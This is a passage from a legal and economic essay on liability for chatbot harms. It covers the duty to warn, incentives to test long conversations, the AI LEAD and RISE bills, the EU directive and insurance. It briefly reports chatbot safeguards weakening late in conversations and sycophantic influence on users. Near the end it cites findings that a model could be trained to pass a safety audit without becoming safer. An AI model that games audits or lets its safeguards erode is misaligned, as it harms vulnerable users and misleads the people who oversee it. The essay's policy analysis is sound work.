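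The crisis protocol may be more useful. ZwillGen reads the requirement to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" as ruling out simple keyword filters. From July 2027, operators must also report how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year, according to LegiScan's *CA SB243*. A plaintiff claiming that safeguards weaken would want to know whether referrals become rarer late in a conversation, but those totals won't show that.

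A family that sues under SB 243 must show that a violation caused an injury. If the developer complied, the family can still bring ordinary product liability and negligence claims, because the statute's duties add to those under other laws. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, would go further. As Rinkerman explains, it would let individuals across the country sue in federal court if a developer carelessly failed to provide adequate warnings and this harmed them.

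### Warning people after release

A manufacturer's duty to warn doesn't always end with the sale. Section 10 of the 1998 Restatement makes a seller liable for failing to warn afterwards if a reasonable seller would have done so. It sets four conditions:

1. The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
2. The seller can identify the people to warn and can reasonably assume that they don't know about the risk.
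3. The seller can get a warning to them, and they can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

These conditions often protect the maker of an old machine that has changed hands several times, but they give a chatbot developer very little protection. OpenAI can reach every user the next time they open ChatGPT, at almost no cost, and it plainly knew of the weakness by 26 August 2025. The condition most open to dispute is that people can act on the warning, for the reasons that apply to users in crisis. California negligence law leads to a similar result, since a manufacturer that learns of a danger after the sale must take reasonable steps, which may include a warning, a repair or a recall.

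Frequent updates strengthen the duty to warn. A developer that changes its model every few weeks keeps testing it and learning about its faults, and can tell users about them with each release. The updates may even make section 10 unnecessary, since the ordinary duty to warn applies to every conversation if each one counts as a new supply of the product. The developer also has to keep its warnings current, because a warning written for one model may be wrong for the next, and newer models aren't always safer.

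A warning is also harder to defend as a permanent answer when the product can be updated. Once a fix is ready, such as the GPT-5 update that OpenAI reported in October 2025, it is hardly reasonable to just tell users to be careful with the old version.

### Proving that a warning would have helped

The plaintiff also has to show that an adequate warning would have changed what happened. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway accepted as sufficient at the start of the case Megan Garcia's allegation that, had she known of the app's dangers, she would have stopped her son, Sewell, from using it and looked for other help. At trial, the defence could have pointed out that Sewell's parents had already confiscated his phone and that he found a way around this. Garcia could have answered that taking the phone showed she was willing to act, and that a parent who knew about the danger would have done more.

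Some states, including Texas, presume that people would have followed an adequate warning unless the defendant proves otherwise. California courts have declined to adopt this presumption. In *Huitt v. Southern California Gas* (2010), the smell that utilities add to gas as a safeguard had faded in new pipes, and two workers were burned when the gas ignited. An appeals court overturned the verdict in their favor because they had not proved that a warning about fading would have prevented the accident. The case is a close and unfavorable precedent for plaintiffs who complain that nobody told them a safeguard could fade.

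The burden of proof can defeat every individual claim even when a warning was worth giving. Suppose a warning would have saved 100 of 1,000 people who came to harm. A developer that left it out was surely careless. But with no other evidence, each family can show only a 10% chance that its relative was one of the 100, and the law normally requires more than 50%. Each family therefore needs evidence about its own relative, such as that the person often asked for reality checks or that a parent had stepped in before.

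The developer may also have useful evidence. 9to5Mac quotes OpenAI's promise to "keep tuning when and how" break reminders appear, which suggests it was collecting data on how people responded. Plaintiffs should ask for that data and for a record of any reminders the user dismissed. Jurors can be receptive to warning claims. According to Frances and colleagues, the jury in the K.G.M. trial concluded that Meta and Google knew their products were dangerous and failed to warn users.

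Developers can cite Ibrahim and colleagues to argue that even an explicit warning would probably have changed nothing. That argument could defeat a failure-to-warn claim, but it would be awkward for a developer that also defends its design by pointing to the notices it gave. If information doesn't protect users from a sycophantic chatbot, a jury has more reason to expect the developer to change the chatbot.

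## What each liability rule encourages developers to do

A developer makes most of its safety decisions long before anyone sues it. It decides how many long conversations to include in training, whether to test how its model behaves after 500 messages, how much of the results to publish, and whether to offer risky uses such as companionship for teenagers. Each decision depends partly on what the developer expects to pay if a user comes to harm. When a court decides who pays for a death in 2025, it therefore also influences how well safeguards will work in future models.

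### Six rules and four choices

The table compares six rules and assumes a developer that cares only about money. That assumption is unfair to some developers, but it shows what each rule rewards. "No liability" is roughly the rule that would apply if Section 230 or the First Amendment protected everything a chatbot wrote. Under strict liability without proof of defect, a developer would pay for any harm its chatbot caused, however good the design. American law applies this rule to blasting, but not to ordinary products. The last rule, often called a safe harbour, protects a developer that meets a set standard, for example by passing an audit.

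| Rule | Training on long conversations | Testing them | Publishing results | Offering risky uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | Only as much as customers or the press demand | Only for the developer's own purposes | Good results only | Any use that makes money |
| Negligence | As much as a reasonable developer would do | Discouraged, unless courts treat a failure to test as careless | Risky, because results prove knowledge | Most uses, with reasonable care |
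| Risk-utility design liability | When the safety gained outweighs the cost | Rewarded where the developer must justify its design (California), less where the plaintiff must propose another (Texas) | Risky if results point to a safer design | Uses with benefits the developer can prove |
| Warnings only | Hardly at all | Enough to write the warning | Rewarded, at least in general terms | Almost any use, with a notice |
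| Strict liability without proof of defect | Until more training would cost more than the harm it prevents | Rewarded | Roughly neutral | Only uses that earn more than the harm they cause |
| Protection for meeting a standard | As much as the standard measures | Only the tests in the standard | Rewarded if the standard requires it | Any use the standard covers |

Negligence and strict liability without proof of defect differ most over risky uses. In a hypothetical case, a developer takes all reasonable care with a companion mode, which earns $2 million a year but still causes $3 million of harm a year. Under negligence, the developer pays nothing because it took reasonable care, so it keeps the mode. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm, loses $1 million a year and drops the mode. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, made the general point in *Strict Liability versus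 Negligence* (1980).

Dropping a risky use can also leave people worse off. Suppose a chatbot's conversations with suicidal users prevent ten deaths a year and cause two. If each death is valued at $10 million, the conversations have a net benefit of $80 million a year. But under strict liability the developer pays $20 million for the two deaths and gets no credit for preventing the ten. If those users bring in only $5 million a year, the developer will end the conversations. Negligence and the risk-utility test handle this better because they count the benefits in the developer's favour. In November 2025, while families were suing it over the deaths of children, Character.AI stopped letting under-18s chat freely with its characters, but nobody knows how many of them were better off as a result.

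A warnings-only rule requires too little of developers, because they could comply by displaying a warning and leaving the model unchanged. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, even the most explicit warning banner did not noticeably reduce a sycophantic chatbot's influence on its users.

How well a safe harbour works depends on the standard developers must meet to qualify. If a law in 2024 had protected developers whose models refused single requests for self-harm instructions, OpenAI would have qualified with GPT-4o, even though the Raines cite a much lower score for the model in multi-turn conversations.

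### When it is cheaper not to test

If the law treats known flaws more harshly than unknown ones, a developer may save money by not testing for them. Suppose a chatbot's safeguards weaken in a way that will cause harm costing 100. A test that would reveal the weakness costs 5 and a fix costs 40, but the developer can't make the fix without first running the test. The developer has a 30% chance of being held liable if it never tested, and an 80% chance if it knew about the weakness and left it. Not testing therefore costs the developer 30 on average, while testing and fixing costs 45.

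| Choice | Expected cost to the developer | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|
| Don't test | 30 | 100 |
| Test and fix | 5 + 40 = 45 | 45 |
| Test and don't fix | 5 + 80 = 85 | 105 |

The developer doesn't test, although testing and fixing would save society 55.

Harsher penalties for known flaws don't change this. Doubling the damages for them would raise the developer's cost in the last row to 165, but the developer wouldn't have chosen that option anyway. Its choice depends on the 30% chance of liability for an untested flaw. If that chance rises above 45%, testing and fixing becomes cheaper than not testing.

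If developers are liable regardless of what they knew, the chance of liability rises to 100%, and the developer compares 100 with 45. A duty to test can also work. If courts treat a failure to test as careless in itself and hold developers that don't test liable 80% of the time, a developer expects to pay 80 if it doesn't test. A regulator could get the same result by fining the developer a little over 15 for not testing.

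Real developers don't know in advance whether there is a flaw. If the chance of one is *p*, testing and fixing any flaw found costs 5 + 40*p* on average. Without a test, the developer expects to pay 30*p*, which is always less, so it won't test however likely the flaw is. If it is liable whether or not it knew of the flaw, it expects to pay 100*p* without a test, so it tests when *p* is above 1/12, or about 8%. The test becomes worthwhile for society at the same point, so this rule, unlike a blanket duty to test, doesn't push developers to search for very unlikely flaws.

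In *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992), Shavell similarly concludes that strict liability gives firms the right incentive to investigate, and that negligence can too if courts also ask whether the firm should have investigated. California's courts do ask this, since negligence there covers what a developer should have known. But a family has to show what a test would have found, which is difficult without access to the model.

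Some evidence suggests that juries punish companies for analyzing risks. In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi gave mock jurors cases about carmakers that had left a danger in place. The jurors tended to award higher punitive damages when the company had first weighed the cost of a repair against the lives it would save. A developer's lawyers could conclude that it is safest not to put such an analysis in writing.

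It is harder to say whether this has affected chatbots. The Raines allege that OpenAI tested GPT-4o with single messages, which fits the example, but they also allege that OpenAI rushed the launch, which could also explain the limited testing. By their own account, OpenAI later tested the model in longer dialogues and published the lower score. A company that cared only about its legal bills would not have published it, so scientific norms, staff and reputation evidently matter too.

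Rules that require firms to publish what they learn about their products' risks can lead them to learn less. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, modelled firms that decide whether to study their products. Firms studied their products more when they could keep bad results to themselves, because a bad result then cost them less. This effect disappears under strict liability, because a firm pays for the harm whether or not it has disclosed the risk.

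A law that requires publication should therefore require testing too. California moved in this direction in September 2026 with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the law requires operators of companion chatbots to maintain crisis protocols and parental controls and to undergo outside audits of child safety. An outside audit makes it harder for a developer to avoid learning about safety problems, but it will reveal safeguards weakening only if the auditors run long conversations and compare early replies with late ones.

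### Whether product liability is worth its cost

In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), Polinsky and Shavell also questioned whether product liability is worth having for widely sold products. They argued that lawsuits may add little safety because companies already lose sales when a popular product turns out to be dangerous, and regulators set safety standards. Many victims also have insurance for their medical bills. Polinsky and Shavell estimated that getting a dollar to an injured person through a lawsuit costs about another dollar in legal and administrative expenses. They cited studies of private aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine, none of which clearly showed that liability had made the product safer.

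The law professors John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010) that the evidence was much too thin for such a broad conclusion. They also had less faith in markets and regulators, and they argued that tort law gives injured people a way to hold a company to account, which a comparison of costs and benefits leaves out.

Polinsky and Shavell's argument against product liability only partly applies to chatbots. ChatGPT is very widely used, and the Raines' lawsuit immediately brought it bad publicity. But customers can punish a company only for dangers they notice, and hardly any user can tell that a safeguard is less reliable at the five-hundredth message than at the fifth. Regulation was also weak in August 2025, when neither New York's nor California's chatbot law was in force. Polinsky and Shavell accept that liability has more value where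 market pressure and regulation are weak.

Developers often object that liability will slow innovation. The evidence from other industries is mixed:

- Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared American manufacturers in the 1980s. At low and moderate levels, higher liability costs went with more research spending. At very high levels, they went with less.
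- Galasso and Luo (2017), in *Tort Reform and Innovation*, found that companies patented fewer medical devices after states limited the liability of doctors and hospitals. Doctors who are worried about lawsuits may be better customers for safer devices.
- In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), the same two economists studied medical implants. After a wave of lawsuits, suppliers of the plastics in them faced much more liability, and patenting of implants fell sharply.
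- Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, studied a 1994 law that ended manufacturers' liability for small aircraft over 18 years old. Accidents became about 14% less likely, apparently because owners and pilots took more care.

None of these studies is about software, and patents measure invention better than safety. Other companies build products on models from developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The implant study suggests that if these developers faced very heavy liability for those products, they might refuse to supply small companies that make useful ones. The aircraft study supports limiting liability when users can protect themselves, as pilots can by filing a flight plan and avoiding flying at night. This argument is weaker for chatbots, because a suicidal 16-year-old can't do much to make one safer.

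### Proposals for and against special AI rules

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, makes the best-known case for stronger liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He wants courts to treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting, so that developers pay for the harm even if they were careful. He would also require them to carry insurance and allow punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been catastrophes. He argues that the law has to charge developers for the risk before a catastrophe happens, because the damage could exceed what any company can pay.

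The argument for punitive damages applies less to long conversations with chatbots. The harm is terrible for each family, but OpenAI can pay for it, so ordinary damages already give the company a reason to prevent it. Weil's first proposal would help plaintiffs more, because a family would no longer have to prove a defect or a safer design. But courts don't treat an activity as abnormally dangerous if it is in common usage, and hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT. Weil could answer that very few companies train such models, but that may not be enough, since electricity transmission counts as common usage under the Restatement even though few companies do it.

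In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues for the opposite approach, relying on general principles of tort, contract and criminal law that judges can apply to new cases as they arise. He thinks lawmakers tend to panic about new technology, from the printing press to ChatGPT, and write rules that protect established companies and discourage experiments. On this view, ordinary negligence and product liability should decide the ChatGPT cases without a special AI statute.

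General principles seem flexible enough, but judges apply them slowly. More than 15 months after OpenAI acknowledged the weakness, no court had decided whether it makes ChatGPT defective. A developer can train several new models in that time. Case-by-case decisions also do little to make developers test before anyone is harmed.

### The AI LEAD Act and the RISE Act

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in the US Senate in September 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the bill, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, argues that AI companies often neglect safe design in their rush to market. The bill would classify AI systems as products and let individuals and attorneys general sue in federal court. A plaintiff could win by proving careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about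 the product, or a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition. The developer would be liable for such a condition even if it had "exercised all possible care".

The bill's definition of design may matter most for testing. It includes training, testing and auditing, as well as "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the covered product". A plaintiff could therefore argue that skipping tests of long conversations was careless design. The provision on warnings also covers risks that the developer should have foreseen, given the scientific knowledge of the time.

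The bill requires proof of a reasonable alternative design unless the design is "manifestly unreasonable". This requirement is attached to claims of careless design, so courts would have to decide whether the requirement also applies to strict liability. The bill counts mental anguish as harm, which would help a user whose only injury was a delusion. It also bars terms of service that unreasonably limit liability, and covers injuries that occur before it becomes law if the plaintiff sues afterwards.

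If a chatbot broke an applicable safety law, the bill would treat it as defective with respect to the risks that law addresses. A developer that obeyed the law could offer its compliance as evidence, but could still lose. Bexis (2025), who writes for a blog on drug and device law, calls this "biased". The objection has some force, because a small breach could establish a defect even if compliance would have changed nothing. But the plaintiff would still have to prove that the defect caused the harm, and if complying with a safety law fully protected developers, the law would give them no reason to do more than it requires.

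Senator Cynthia Lummis's *RISE Act of 2025* (US Senate, 2025) would give developers immunity from some lawsuits if they disclose more about their models. A developer would have to publish a description of how it trained and tested its model, along with the instructions that shape the model's behaviour, and tell professionals about known limitations and failure modes. In return, those professionals could not sue the developer over errors that occur while a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, is using the product to serve a client. The immunity would not cover reckless or wilful conduct. Senator Lummis's office argued in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* that current liability rules hold back innovation by exposing developers to legal risk even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly.

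The RISE Act would not have protected OpenAI against the Raines, because their son was not a professional serving a client. But its update rule has the same flaw as the testing example. A developer that discovers a new and serious failure mode must update its documents within 30 days or lose its immunity for harm that the delay causes. The 30 days start when the developer "discovers" the failure, so a developer that never tests long conversations does not have to report a weakness in them.

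Neither bill has become law. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed both only as introduced in early August. The AI LEAD Act gained three co-sponsors in March 2026, Peter Welch, Angus King and Marsha Blackburn, but PolicyRisk lists no roll-call votes for it. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, which is also when their lead sponsors, Durbin and Lummis, leave the Senate. Hawley could reintroduce the AI LEAD Act.

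### Other bills in Congress and the states

Several newer federal proposals address other dangers. In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose AI agents cause harm (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The same day, a leading Senate Democrat published a framework for catastrophic risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Hawley and Chris Murphy want developers and operators of AI agents to face civil and criminal liability for hacking (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

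A Senate draft from September 2026 bears more directly on known weaknesses. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported that negotiators were discussing a duty on companies to design safe AI products. If the duty covers only risks that a company knows about, it will reward companies that don't look for risks, so the final wording should include those they ought to have discovered. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would also override state AI laws. Depending on the wording, that could affect California's rules for companion chatbots.

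Other bills would impose testing directly. Steptoe's tracker includes the People-First Chatbot Act, which would require monthly risk assessments and let individuals sue, and the SAFE KIDS Act, which would require annual independent audits. Neither had advanced past introduction by August. The House passed the KIDS Act in June 2026, but its chatbot provisions mainly require providers to tell minors that they are talking to an AI and that it does not provide advice from licensed professionals.

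In Illinois, two leading developers backed rival bills. OpenAI supported SB 3444, which covers only "critical harms" such as mass casualties or at least $1 billion in property damage. The bill would protect developers that had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, according to a Wired article reprinted in Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026). Anthropic supported SB 3261, which would make developers liable if their model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress, including through self-harm (Fortune, 2026). Experts told Fortune in April that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass.

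SB 3444 would not affect a case about one user's death. SB 3261 matters much more for long conversations. As Fortune describes that bill, a family would have to prove only that the model caused the harm, which is close to strict liability without proof of defect. Companies might respond by excluding children. The contest over these bills gives some support to Dickinson's warning that large companies will shape the rules meant to constrain them, although here the companies wanted quite different rules.

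According to Pillsbury, an early version of California's SB 813 included a safe harbour, which gave developers a defence against some civil claims if an approved private body had certified their system. Under the version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, audits are voluntary and offer no immunity. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that follows an approved standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Senator McNerney's office says the law takes effect on 1 January, but the state has until 2028 to set the criteria for auditors.

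A developer that passes a good audit of long conversations can show the result to a jury, and a plaintiff can point out what the audit missed. This is probably better than immunity, at least while tests remain unreliable. OpenAI's own scores have been unstable, and Kutasov and colleagues' results suggest that a developer could train a model to pass an audit without making it safer.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

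The European Union has gone further than Congress. Its new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026, the date by which member states must put it into national law. Older products remain under the 1985 directive. A model released in November 2026 would therefore fall under the old rules unless a later update changed it substantially, because the new directive treats such an update as a new product.

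The new EU directive classifies software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the user's device or on the company's computers. This rules out OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially. But the directive's preamble states that information is not a product. Under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice held in *Krone* (2021) that a newspaper was not liable for a health column that mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their feet for hours instead of minutes. Developers will no doubt argue that a chatbot's bad reply is more like the column than like faulty software.

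A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, the needs of the product's intended users, and any ability it has to learn after release. This test does not depend on what the manufacturer knew. A manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states can restrict this defence. A developer that merely chose not to test can't use it, so the directive gives developers much less reason to avoid looking for defects than a rule based on knowledge does.

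Developers also remain responsible for updates. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it marketed the product. It can't use this defense if the defect came from an update under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. OpenAI controls every update to ChatGPT, so if it learned that safeguards weaken and had a fix, it could not rely on the model's condition at launch. However, a better version does not by itself prove the earlier one was defective.

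The rules on evidence may help claimants most. Many European countries give the parties to a lawsuit little right to see each other's documents. Under the directive, a claimant who makes a plausible case can ask the court to order disclosure of relevant evidence, with limits to protect trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court must presume the product was defective. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows the defect or link is likely. The developer can try to rebut these presumptions.

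Suppose a family produces a chat log in which the replies start out sound and later become dangerous. A court could order the developer to disclose its tests of long conversations in a form that ordinary people can understand. A developer that ran no such tests would have nothing to disclose, but the family could rely on the presumption for technically complex cases.

The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, which would include a diagnosed psychosis but perhaps not a month of false beliefs. The AI LEAD Act covers more kinds of harm. As Bexis notes, it is also stricter about broken safety rules, because a violation establishes a defect under the Act but only creates a presumption of one under the directive. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made negligence claims over AI easier to prove, so European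 negligence claims still depend mostly on national law.

### Insurers and developers that cannot pay

Insurers could encourage developers to test long conversations. An insurer that expects to pay claims for deaths has reason to ask how well safeguards work after 500 messages, and to charge more if the developer doesn't know. In *Insuring AI* (2022), Anat Lior proposes private insurance as an alternative to regulation in some areas of AI. However, in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), Abraham and Schwarcz argue that insurers often do little to make their customers safer.

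Many insurers would rather not cover AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators to let them exclude AI liabilities from some policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusion. In October 2025, the newspaper reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources disputed the figure. Awards of $10 million in each of the 33 coordinated ChatGPT cases would total $330 million.

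If an insurance policy excludes the harm, the developer has to pay for it. This gives a large company a stronger incentive to prevent harm, since it can't rely on an insurer to pay. A company that applies for insurance generally has to disclose serious risks it knows about, so testing may also raise its premium or leave it without cover. California bars insurance for wilful acts and punitive damages, so a developer that consciously ignored a weakness would have to pay any punitive damages itself.

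No rule works well on a developer that can't pay, which economists call judgment-proof. Suppose, in the testing example, that the harm would be 1,000 but has only a 10% chance of happening. The average harm is still 100. But a developer worth only 200 can't lose more than 200, so it expects to pay 20 if it doesn't test and 45 if it tests and fixes the flaw. It therefore won't test, even if it is liable regardless of what it knew.

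Character.AI shows how quickly a company's ability to pay can shrink. Investors once valued it at more than $1 billion, but it announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). In early December a buyer won its platform at auction, subject to court approval, with a bid of just over $32 million, according to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). That sum would cover three awards of $10 million if nobody else had a claim to it, but secured lenders and bankruptcy costs are usually paid first. Whether or not lawsuits caused the collapse, its effect on later plaintiffs is much the same.

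Bankruptcy normally halts lawsuits against the company, and a buyer at a bankruptcy auction usually acquires the business free of most old claims. Character.AI says the service will keep running, and that the accounts and data of under-18s will not transfer to the buyer. A chatbot can stay in use after the company that built it is gone, while the people it allegedly harmed wait to see how much of the sale price is left for them. If the product stays the same, the new owner could still be liable for harm that occurs after the sale, and would have trouble claiming it had no warning of the danger.

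When a developer is bankrupt, plaintiffs need another defendant. The AI LEAD Act would make a deployer (a company that uses or operates the system) pay in the developer's place. That would help if, for example, a toymaker had built a talking bear on a bankrupt company's model. It would also give the toymaker a reason to choose a developer likely to stay in business. But Character.AI both developed and ran its app, so there was no separate deployer to pay in its place. A family would have to hold a supplier liable instead, as Megan Garcia tried to do with Google. The EU directive lets member states use compensation schemes when the liable company is insolvent, but doesn't require them to.

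Weil's proposal for compulsory insurance addresses the problem more directly, because the policy would outlast the company. It would work only if insurers were willing to sell such policies at a price small developers could afford, and the recent exclusions suggest that many are not. A legislature could instead require each developer to set aside money in proportion to its number of users. This would make it harder for small companies to enter the market, but it would also stop them from offering companionship to millions of people while holding almost nothing in reserve in case the safeguards failed.
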